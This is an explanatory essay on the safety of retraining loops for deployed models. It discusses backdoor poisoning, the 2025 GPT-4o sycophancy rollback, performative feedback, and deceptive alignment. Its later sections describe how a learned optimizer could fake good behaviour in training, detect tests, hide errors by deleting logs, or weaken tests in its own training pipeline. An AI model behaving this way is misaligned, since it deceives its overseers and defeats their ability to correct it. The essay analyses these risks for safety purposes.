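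False reports can also harm innocent parties. Bursztein describes how users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its score. He advises companies not to penalise anyone based on feedback alone. If the bank receives a wave of disputes against one merchant, somebody should check a sample before the next model is trained on them. Otherwise, the model may learn to block that merchant's customers.

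### How few examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes poisoned data in language models. The study, by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so it does not directly measure what happens when an operator retrains a deployed model.

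Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase, by planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing the phrase followed by gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

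The result also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to what a retraining loop does. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In one set of experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, but the rate varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, so an operator can't count on the next release to remove it. Anthropic cautions that the pretraining backdoors were simple and designed to trigger low-stakes behaviours.

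Backdoors are also hard to find by testing, because a model that behaves normally without the trigger will pass an offline test that doesn't contain it. Checking the labels may not help either. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) considers an attack on intrusion detectors in which the planted examples are harmless and correctly labelled, but carry a hidden watermark. The retrained detector learns to associate the watermark with harmless traffic, and the attacker can then add the watermark to malicious traffic.

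### Defences and the time they add

Bursztein recommends shadow running and a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every version of the model must classify accurately before launch. The dataset is like the bank's file of past frauds. These and the other defences take different amounts of time.

| Defence | What it can catch | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on reports per account | Many false labels from a few accounts | Almost none |
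| Robust training | A minority of extreme examples | Some extra computing time |
| Golden dataset | A new version that misses known attacks | Minutes to run, longer to keep current |
| Shadow running | A sudden change in scores | Hours to days |
| Holding back new data for checks | False labels that later evidence corrects | The whole holding period |

Holding data back costs the most. If the bank waits H days before training on new labels, the average response time becomes

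L + H + P/2 + R

With the earlier figures for daily retraining, holding labels for seven days raises the delay from 8 days to 15. The bank could hold back only the labels that look suspicious, but genuine new fraud also looks unusual, so the bank may delay the examples it most needs.

Like the simple traffic monitor, a comparison of each version with its predecessor can miss slow poisoning, because little changes between releases. The bank can also compare the candidate with a version from six months ago. That comparison will also show ordinary drift, so somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate, perhaps by checking where the new examples came from.

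Attackers may also target the monitor that decides when to retrain. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on drift detectors for malware. These detectors differ from malware classifiers in purpose and technique, so an operator cannot assume that protecting the classifier also protects the detector.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

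In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the incident, which did not involve an attacker.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

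Even a useful signal, such as users' ratings, can make retraining favor flattery over honesty if it has too much weight. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes when the weight passes one third.

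Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that uses those ratings. Cursor noticed its model avoiding edits because a metric it monitored got worse, but OpenAI's metrics had improved.

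| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the release |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behaviour fell short, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The rollback began four days after the first users received the update and finished about a day later. Five days is short compared with the time a bank waits for fraud labels, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Changing the model's instructions was faster than the rollback, much as a bank can add a hand-written rule before a new fraud model is ready.

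OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should be a better label than a quick thumbs-up but takes longer to collect.

### When the model changes its own training data

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. If a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the next model learns from that default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges under such feedback.

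Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Each retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ), using the θ of the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Three quantities determine whether retraining will reach such a point:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure the second difference by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
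- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When γ is large, a small change in the data moves the best parameters only slightly.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. With ε at 0.25 and β/γ at 2, the distance at least halves each time, so less than 0.1% of it remains after ten retrainings. If the condition fails, retraining may never converge, though it sometimes does.

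The simplest case has a model that outputs one number θ, and outcomes that average μ + εθ. Here μ is what the average would be if the model had no effect. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for the latest data is their average, so

θ(next) = μ + εθ

A stable θ has to satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ* = μ/(1 − ε). Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update gives

θ(next) − θ* = ε(θ − θ*)

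Each retraining multiplies the error by ε, so the error shrinks when |ε| is below 1 and grows when |ε| is above 1. The table starts at θ = 0 with μ = 0.2.

| ε | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.266 | Settles at 0.267 |
| −0.5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.125 | Settles at 0.133 |
| −1 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.000 | Alternates for ever |
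| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 1.625 | Grows without limit |

The lender's ε is positive, because high predicted risk causes more defaults. The bank's is probably negative, because high scores for gift-card purchases drive thieves elsewhere and leave less of that fraud for the next model to learn from. If the thieves react mildly, the scores settle. If they all leave when the score passes some threshold and return when it drops below that threshold, successive models can alternate between strict and lenient. Keeping older data in the training set would dampen the swings.

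The theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever the operator deploys it. The bank cannot count on this, because thieves learn new tricks. Later work relaxes some of the conditions. A survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers settings where a model's effects build up over time. It also reports that generative models retrained partly on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough. With too much generated data, language models can lose part of the variety in their original data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates this problem, known as model collapse, to these stability results. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives stability from a different property, low regret, which means doing nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

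A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. With μ (the coin's fixed bias) at 0.2 and ε (the prediction's influence) at 0.25, retraining settles on a model that, in one of two situations, predicts heads with 76.7% probability, and heads comes up 76.7% of the time. In the same situation, the model with the lowest error predicts 90%, and heads comes up 80% of the time. Its prediction is ten percentage points too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170. Ordinary retraining does not find this model because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change the outcomes.

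### Selecting models that change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a news recommender can predict clicks better in two ways. It can learn what its users like, or it can change the users, for instance by driving away those who are hard to predict. The second way may raise accuracy without being what the designers wanted. An algorithm that considers only its current prediction isn't rewarded for changing its users, because the benefit comes later. The paper calls such an incentive hidden, though a different training procedure might find it.

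An outer selection loop can reveal a learner's incentive to make its users more predictable. One study used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. A learner that happened to make its users more predictable early in an interval scores well by the end, so the outer loop copies it without any learner having to plan this. A company that tries several versions for a month and keeps the one with the best figures selects in a similar way.

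Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can improve its later results by doing worse now. In the first, it predicts two random quantities, and a deliberately bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
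|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers told each agent to maximise only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour, which is giving up reward now to change future conditions.

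Ordinary learners almost never took the hidden route in either test. With population-based training they often did, especially in large populations with frequent selection. This happened even when the outer loop evaluated only one step, apparently because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is benefiting from that. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, can make the same mistake without an outer loop. From a deliberately chosen starting point, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents settled on mostly cooperating.

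The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with accuracy below 60%, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so only the more accurate ones seemed to benefit from the hidden incentive.

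The simulation shows that selection can increase such changes in users, but not how often this happens in real services. It was crude, and its designers built in the users' reactions, so ordinary recommenders changed their users too.

### Swapping models between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a share p of the other agents cooperate, an agent arriving in a new environment can expect a reward of p − 0.5 if it defects and p − 1 if it cooperates. Defecting is now better by 0.5 whatever the others do, so the outer loop no longer favours cooperation.

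The rotation has to be long enough that a learner doesn't return to its old environment before the next selection. In both small tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down almost to the level of ordinary learners. It also stopped any Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

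Swapping failed in the news simulation. It did not noticeably reduce the changes to users under population-based training, and it slowed learning without such training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the simulation diverge over time. One copy may end up with mostly sports readers and another with mostly political readers, so a recommender that has learned from the first is badly prepared for the second.

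A company could try the method by rotating candidate models among groups of customers. It works only if the groups do not influence each other, but users share articles across groups. A bank would have the same problem, because thieves blocked by one group's model can open accounts in another group.

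## Does adapting outside the model keep the model simple?

A retraining loop can be slow, and attackers can poison it, but it may also make training less likely to produce a learned optimizer, because people and software outside the model do the adapting. Hubinger and colleagues built a toy model of when training favours learned optimizers. They did not apply it to retraining, but a small extension gives a rough idea of how much a loop could help.

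### When training favours run-time optimization

The toy model measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Suppose a system will meet N situations, each needing a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits in total. Training can spend these bits on rules for particular situations or on an ability to search for good actions during use. Let x be the number of bits this ability adds in any situation, and f(x) the number of training bits it costs to build. Training divides the remaining P − f(x) bits among the N situations, so each situation gets

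(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training finds the x that maximizes this total. Each bit of run-time optimization helps in every situation, because the system can apply its whole search to the situation it is in, whereas each bit used for tuning helps in only one.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose f(x) = x², P = 10,000 and N = 100. Without run-time optimization, each situation gets 100 bits. Each extra bit of run-time optimization takes about 2x bits from training, which would otherwise have given each situation 2x/100 bits. Adding more helps until 2x reaches 100, so the best x is 50. That uses 2,500 bits and leaves 7,500 for tuning, or 75 per situation. Each situation then gets 75 + 50 = 125 bits.

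With the same f and P, the result depends heavily on the number of situations:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2,500 | 2,501 |
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 505 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing with four situations, but with 200 or more, training uses all 10,000 available bits on search, and x stops at 100 only because 100² reaches that limit.

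Hubinger and colleagues note that the computing power available during use also limits x. A card-fraud classifier, for example, has to answer while the shopper waits. If it has time for only five bits of search, each situation gets 104.75 bits, less than 5% more than with no search.

They call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Nobody can say exactly what counts as a situation. The bank could treat all card purchases as one situation, or count gift cards bought from new devices separately. The model assumes that the cost of building a search ability doesn't depend on N, because a search algorithm is much the same in every situation. It also assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. In practice, a rule learned from gift-card fraud may also catch fraud involving prepaid phone credit, so training needs fewer separate rules and gains less from search.

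### Adding retraining to the toy model

Now suppose the same 100 situations arrive in 25 groups of four, and the operator retrains the model from scratch for each group. Each training cycle gets 400 of the 10,000 bits. The best x for a version that handles only four situations is 2, which uses four bits. That leaves 396 bits for tuning, or 99 per situation. Adding x gives each situation 101 bits in total.

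| Training cycles | Situations per version | Best x | Bits per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 105 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 101 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 |

The amount of training per situation is the same in every row. Frequent retraining reduces the advantage of search because each version uses it in fewer situations before the operator replaces that version. With 25 cycles, the pull towards a learned optimizer nearly vanishes, as expected from the retraining reply. But performance drops by 24 bits per situation, about a fifth of what the version trained once achieves.

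This result depends on discarding the search ability. Suppose the operator instead uses 2,500 bits on an initial training run that builds an x of 50, then fine-tunes that model 25 times with 300 bits each. Each update adds 75 bits of tuning per situation, so the total is again 125. Large language models are closer to this case than to the one with 25 fresh starts, because their developers do one long initial training run and then adjust the result many times.

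Short updates would not build that ability by themselves. If each cycle inherits the previous version's x but training optimizes only for the next four situations, x still stops at 2. Another bit would take about four bits of training and gain only four, one in each situation, because the benefit to later versions doesn't count. In the toy model, then, the danger comes from a long and varied initial run, and frequent updates neither add to it nor remove it.

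The extension also overstates what retraining can do, because it assumes the operator can train for each situation before the deployed model meets it. A real retraining loop needs examples first. A three-hour burst of card testing starts and ends within one cycle, so the deployed model has no tuning for it and gets only x, which is two bits for the version trained from scratch and 50 for the one that can search. Retraining therefore misses the cases where run-time optimization would help most.

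Operators may select for that help without intending to. A bank that tests candidate models on payments newer than the training data will favour whichever model best handles new patterns. This test is good practice for fraud detection, and the selection effect is probably small when the bank has only a few candidates of similar design. It would matter more for a company choosing among very different general models.

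### Search in narrow tasks

Training may still produce a learned optimizer when the model has fewer situations to handle. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that only has to solve one long, complicated maze. Storing every turn takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes can be short. Training that favours simple programs might therefore find the general method, even though the model faces only one situation.

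Tasks that involve people may also favour optimizers, because people plan. A model that predicts a fraudster's next trick has to represent how the fraudster searches for a way past the bank's checks, and it might reuse that machinery to search for actions of its own. Retraining helps because a model that only has to recognise the tricks fraudsters used last week has less need to work out what they will try next.

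Time limits favor fixed heuristics, since training can do the work in advance. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a learned optimizer arises anyway, a strict time limit makes it more likely to have the wrong objective, because the intended objective may take longer to compute than a rough substitute.

It also matters whether training can produce an optimizer at all. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that mostly have to improve performance, and an optimizer's search algorithm may not help until much of it is in place. A short run from fresh weights may end before then. Repeated fine-tuning keeps any useful parts built in earlier runs, so it probably gives training more chances to complete the algorithm.

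### Low-stakes decisions

If the deployed model turns out to be an optimizer with the wrong objective, or simply a bad heuristic, retraining can still keep the damage small when the stakes are low in Christiano's sense. Stakes are low when people care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain, and hardly care about any small number of decisions.

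In the formal version, a system makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of choosing y at step t if the system then acts as its designers intend at every later step. The stakes, ρ, are the most that one choice can change this value. The delay, k, is the number of steps before a decision can influence the model in use. The aim is to finish within

O(ρk√T)

of the value that a well-aligned system would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". This shortfall is called regret.

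The calculation works by splitting the total loss into the losses from single steps. If y_t is the system's choice and y*_t is what the aligned system would have chosen, then

total loss = sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

A mistake may leave the bank in a worse position for the next payment, but U_t already includes that effect. The remaining task is to reduce the single-step losses, and training on the decisions that come up in practice should do this. When the inputs change, the model does badly for a while and then improves, so nobody has to foresee the change as long as the bank can tolerate some bad decisions in the meantime.

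Since the total loss grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision eventually becomes small, but how soon depends strongly on the delay. If we treat each day's payments as one decision and ignore the constant, the bound on the average daily loss with an eight-day delay is 8ρ/√T. This bound stays at or above ρ, the loss on the worst possible day, through day 64, and takes 6,400 days, more than 17 years, to fall to a tenth of ρ. With a one-day delay, it takes 100 days. A bank would probably do far better than this worst case, but the guarantee has little practical use for an operator whose labels arrive late.

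Nobody has proved that neural networks achieve the bound, either. Such proofs exist for gradient descent when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss isn't. Christiano argues informally that if gradient descent can't find the best weights, the same limitation will also hold back the aligned model used for comparison. He has said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

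Standard proofs also compare the system with one fixed model, which can be a weak standard when P(y|x) changes. In the earlier example where new and known devices swapped fraud rates, a system could match the best single model for January and March together and still be useless in both months. Christiano's argument needs a comparison with an aligned model that changes over time, and he expects similar methods to provide that comparison.

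### When the low-stakes assumptions fail

The argument depends on the operator being able to score each decision correctly. For card payments, a label usually provides that score eventually. In OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, each bad answer was minor, but more training on the same user ratings would not have fixed the problem. Christiano makes the same point about slower and larger changes, arguing that a society could prevent every sudden disaster and still deteriorate through thousands of small AI decisions that nobody understands well enough to score.

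It also assumes that the system cannot interfere with its own training or do anything irreversible within k steps. A system that checks single payments for fraud easily meets this condition, but an agent that can publish a confidential document does not.

Even reversible mistakes can add up if many systems make them together. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario from Christiano in which AI systems run large-scale infrastructure. At first, people can probably recover when one system fails. As they rely on these systems more, they may become unable to recover from many failing at once, which seems most likely during a war or natural disaster. Copies with the same weights are especially likely to fail together, so an operator who works out ρ for one copy should also consider what happens if every copy makes the same choice on the same day.

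### Whether constant updating makes learned optimizers safer

Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization," has argued that continuing to update a model throughout deployment does little to reduce the danger from learned optimizers, even though each update could correct a model that starts to pursue the wrong objective. A system that updates after every step is, at step 1,000, the same as a system trained for 999 steps and then deployed. If those 999 steps would produce a learned optimizer with the wrong objective in training, they would also produce one in deployment. Updating in the real world may even be more dangerous, since developers usually keep ordinary training in a closed environment.

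Hubinger's argument also depends on treating a catastrophe as an outcome nobody can undo. An update after step 1,000 can stop the model from repeating what it did at that step, but it can't reverse a catastrophe that has already happened. He therefore looks for guarantees about the worst case.

The opposing argument is that even if constant updating doesn't affect which objective a model acquires, it could make the model less likely to act on a bad one, because correction comes quickly and the model can easily learn to predict it. Someone who doubts that worst-case guarantees are achievable will value even a modest reduction in risk. Hubinger accepts that updating might make it harder for a model to act on a bad objective. But he doesn't think delaying misbehaviour is always good, because early misbehaviour that people can repair serves as a warning.

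This disagreement is partly about stakes. Christiano's argument applies to the bank's fraud model, where the hopeful view is mostly right. But Hubinger's objection seems decisive for a system that could do permanent damage in one step.

### Information available only at run time

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has suggested a different reason why retraining might matter. He thinks a learned optimizer appears mainly because some information is available only at run time. Training fixes the weights before that information arrives, so the model needs a way to process it later. If somebody could find the best possible weights again before every action, those weights would not need to contain a second optimizer. If they still contained one, Wentworth would blame the objective the designers had chosen.

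Hubinger replied with the case of a model that takes one small training step after each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning without a deployment stage. If the environment is varied enough to reward search, the model will learn to search. Wentworth answered that he meant complete optimization before each action. They were largely describing different procedures, and Wentworth agreed that his would take too much computation to be practical.

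Real retraining loops are much closer to Hubinger's case. Cursor releases a version at most once every five hours, and the bank waits days for labels. Between releases, the deployed model receives inputs that were not in its training data. As in the toy model, shorter intervals reduce the new information each version has to handle, but even a bank model retrained every second would still have to process the details of the next payment.

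*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) prompted a related dispute by arguing that AI systems may learn useful human concepts just by learning to predict the world, though Wentworth gave only a 10% chance of things working out without special effort. A later reviewer objected that any learning system might contain a malign hypothesis, a part of the model that predicts well but serves some other aim.

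Wentworth replied that such a hypothesis would normally lose influence whenever it gave anything but its best prediction. Suppose a system starts with 1% confidence in a malign hypothesis and 99% in an honest one. If the malign hypothesis gives a 10% probability to something that happens and the honest one gives it 90%, the system's confidence in the malign hypothesis drops to about 0.11%. After a second such mistake, it is about 0.01%. Unless something in the environment lets the malign hypothesis regain influence, it ends up with none.

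This did not reassure the reviewer, because the hypothesis could use its limited influence for one irreversible act, such as changing the system into something openly malign. The reviewer suggested one defence, which is to have the system ask a person whenever its hypotheses disagree strongly. This works before the system acts, whereas retraining works only afterwards. But the system must be unable to manipulate the person it asks, and the reviewer considered this requirement a serious difficulty for systems meant to learn human values.

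### Deceptive alignment and the threat of modification

Deceptive alignment is the case in which retraining could be most misleading, because the operator sees good behaviour and concludes that the loop is working. Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for it:

1. The learned optimizer has an objective that extends across updates to its weights.
2. It can represent the fact that training selects for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
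3. It expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can do something to stop it.

They illustrate this with an agent in a small grid. Training rewards the agent for going to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The agent plays five episodes. After each of the first two, the developers change its objective to A if it went to B. After the second, they freeze the weights. The table adds a version in which updates continue throughout.

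| Behaviour | Visits to B if updates stop after two episodes | Visits to B if updates never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to B at once | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to A twice, then to B | 3 | 1 |
| Always goes to A | 0 | 0 |

If the last stage is frozen, the agent best achieves its own objective by behaving well in training. When updates continue instead, good behaviour gains it nothing, because it can reach B only once no matter when it tries. It may as well go to B in the first episode, where the developers would discover the problem.

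An agent that cannot tell which episode it is in might still gamble. If it goes to B with probability p each time, and updates stop after two episodes, its expected number of visits is

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)²

The first part, 1 − (1 − p)², is the chance of being caught in training, which brings one visit. The rest is the chance of getting through training multiplied by the average number of visits in the last three episodes. The expression is largest at p = 5/9, about 0.56, where the expected number of visits is 1.13. Hubinger and colleagues give a somewhat higher value of p, about 0.61. Hiding the date from the agent therefore doesn't make it behave well, but it does make it likely to be caught during the two training episodes, with a probability of about 80% at p = 5/9.

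Continued retraining removes the advantage of waiting only if no later opportunity is much better than the first. The agent would do best to wait if a visit to B in the fifth episode counted ten times as much, or if it would later have a chance to disable the updates. Because the optimizer acts on what it expects, a mistaken belief that such a chance will come could have the same effect. Hubinger and colleagues add that an optimizer that assigns some probability to any regularity eventually ending would also assign some to training ending.

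A loop that releases fixed versions also differs from one that updates after every action, because the model's actions don't change its weights between releases. If retraining takes eight days, the model faces no threat of modification for eight days at a time, though the operator can still shut it down.

### What retraining does to a hidden objective

The choice between fine-tuning and training from scratch may matter more than how often the operator releases a new version. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so an objective can survive from version to version, and an optimizer can help it survive by scoring well. If the bank trains each version from scratch, good behaviour doesn't preserve the old version's objective. This removes one reason for deception, although a version about to be replaced might have more reason to act soon. Training from scratch loses this advantage if the new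 version learns from text or decisions that the old one produced. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set aside training that builds a completely new algorithm each time, and say only that some of their concerns might still apply.

More training on ordinary examples may do little to change the objective of a model that is already deceptive. Its outputs match what training rewards, so the updates have almost nothing to correct. Hubinger and colleagues call this "crystallization". The objective changes only through random drift or a general pressure towards simpler or faster models. A hundred successful retrainings would then be weak evidence that the objective is good.

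Correcting a failure can also teach a model to hide it better. Suppose an agent deletes a log file to hide an error, and a test catches it. An update that penalises this behaviour could make the agent less inclined to hide errors or better at avoiding detection, and either would improve the test score. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a more careful training process might respond to a suspicious failure by scrambling the weights or triggering human oversight. In a retraining loop, the operator could stop fine-tuning that line of models and go back to a version from before the problem.

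Tests will miss the problem if the model behaves differently during them. Hubinger and colleagues think an optimizer might detect differences between testing and deployment, such as a simulated environment, a shorter run, fewer stored memories and the absence of good opportunities to misbehave. Shadow running removes the simulated environment, since the candidate receives live inputs. But the candidate's decisions have no effect, and a sufficiently capable system might detect that too.

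All of this was theory when Hubinger and colleagues published it in 2019. It applies only to systems that can represent their own training, and the bank's classifier, which sees only the amount, the device and similar features, almost certainly cannot.

### Frozen weights that still adapt

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, although a retraining loop is supposed to keep each version fixed. Suppose the bank uses a language model to review payments. On the first day of the gift-card scheme, an investigator adds descriptions of three confirmed frauds to the model's instructions, and the model then begins to flag similar purchases. It has adapted at run time using information in its context (the text it reads before answering), without a change to its weights or a new release.

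By 2019, researchers had already built systems with this ability on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues cite two projects that trained networks on many different reinforcement-learning tasks. Both teams claimed that their networks ran learning procedures of their own, and one based this claim on its network's ability to handle very different environments without retraining for each one. Hubinger and colleagues considered this the closest that existing research had come to producing learned optimizers.

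Memory extends such adaptation beyond a single task. The same paper describes a network that carries information from one episode to the next, so it can learn over long periods, and calls such a design "completely hypothetical". An agent with frozen weights now gets much of the same effect by writing notes to a file and reading them the next day. Memory also makes complex search easier by giving a system more time to complete a long calculation. A deceptive optimizer could use memory to work out the training objective faster than weight updates could correct its own objective.

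Notes also make testing harder. A bank can test one set of weights before release, but the agent's behaviour will depend on both the weights and the notes. If an agent may or may not have each of 20 notes, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations, and the agent can keep adding notes. An attacker who gets a false note into the file can affect later decisions without poisoning any training data.

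The operator can treat the notes as part of the version. It can clear them after each task, or keep new notes out of use until somebody has checked them. This brings back some of the delay that the notes were meant to avoid, because adaptation must again go through a release process. For a fraud reviewer, a bank might require checks on notes that loosen a rule, but immediately allow notes that only send more payments to a person for review.

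### Less time to test each version

An operator can reduce the need for run-time adaptation by releasing more often, but each version then gets less testing. Suppose a test system runs 1,000 trials an hour and must finish before the next version is ready. A version that passes n trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level.

| Time between versions | Trials per version | Failure rate that testing could miss |
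|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 168,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1 day | 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 1 in about 330 |

More test machines would improve every row, and the operator can still learn from trials of the previous version if the change was small. Failures that take days to appear are harder to deal with. A five-hour cycle can include a three-day test only if the operator overlaps the tests of many versions, and then the response time is at least three days.

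Incremental updating is the extreme case, because it changes the weights after every example. In Dasari's simulations, it made the timing of full retraining almost irrelevant. But the operator cannot fully test weights that will change again with the next payment, and has to test the update rule instead, including how it responds to poisoned examples. There is then little difference between saying that the model learns and saying that software outside the model keeps changing it.

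### AI agents inside the loop

The retraining reply rests on the assumption that whatever does the adapting is easier to trust than a model that adapts by itself. That is plausible when engineers choose the data and approve the release, but less clear when AI agents do this work. An agent that looks for the training data, reward and settings that will produce the best next version is itself searching for good actions. The fraud classifier can stay a fixed heuristic, but the organisation now depends on an optimizer in the retraining pipeline.

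The agent's decisions also have higher stakes than the classifier's. A wrong score affects one payment, while a bad release affects all 160,000 payments the large bank handles each day until somebody reverses it. An agent with access to the training code could weaken a test or exclude the examples that would correct a fault. Either would break the assumption that the system can't interfere with training. If the same loop produced the agent's next version, the agent would also have a way to end the threat of modification, which is one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. The loop can go wrong even if no agent plans any of this, because selecting versions by their results can also reward hidden incentives.

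One defence, in the spirit of Drexler's proposal, is to keep the stages separate and inspect what passes between them. One agent could propose a training set, another could train the candidate, and another could test it, with a person approving the release. Each stage leaves something to examine, such as a list of added examples, a set of weights or a test report. A single agent that learns as it works might leave only a change in its behaviour. Separate stages also let the operator limit each agent's permissions, so the agent choosing the data can't edit the tests.

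How much this helps depends on whether the stages fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss a harmful change 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it 10% of the time. Using different models, simple programs and some human checks should bring the rate closer to 0.1%, but it takes longer, which adds to R.

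General-purpose models make the separation harder to maintain. Drexler's picture of many specialised services suited a period when developers usually trained a system for one task. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to different tasks. The resulting services may look separate but share most of their weights and any ability to search that the model learned in its initial training.

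The toy model suggests why an operator might choose such a model anyway. If another company has already built a model with an x of 50, the operator can spend all 400 bits of each cycle on tuning. Each situation then gets 400/4 + 50 = 150 bits, compared with 101 for a version trained from scratch. A bank may still prefer a small classifier for scoring payments because it is fast and cheap to run. Those advantages matter less for slower, more varied work such as investigating a suspicious account, and there the bank could easily end up retraining a model that already optimizes at run time.
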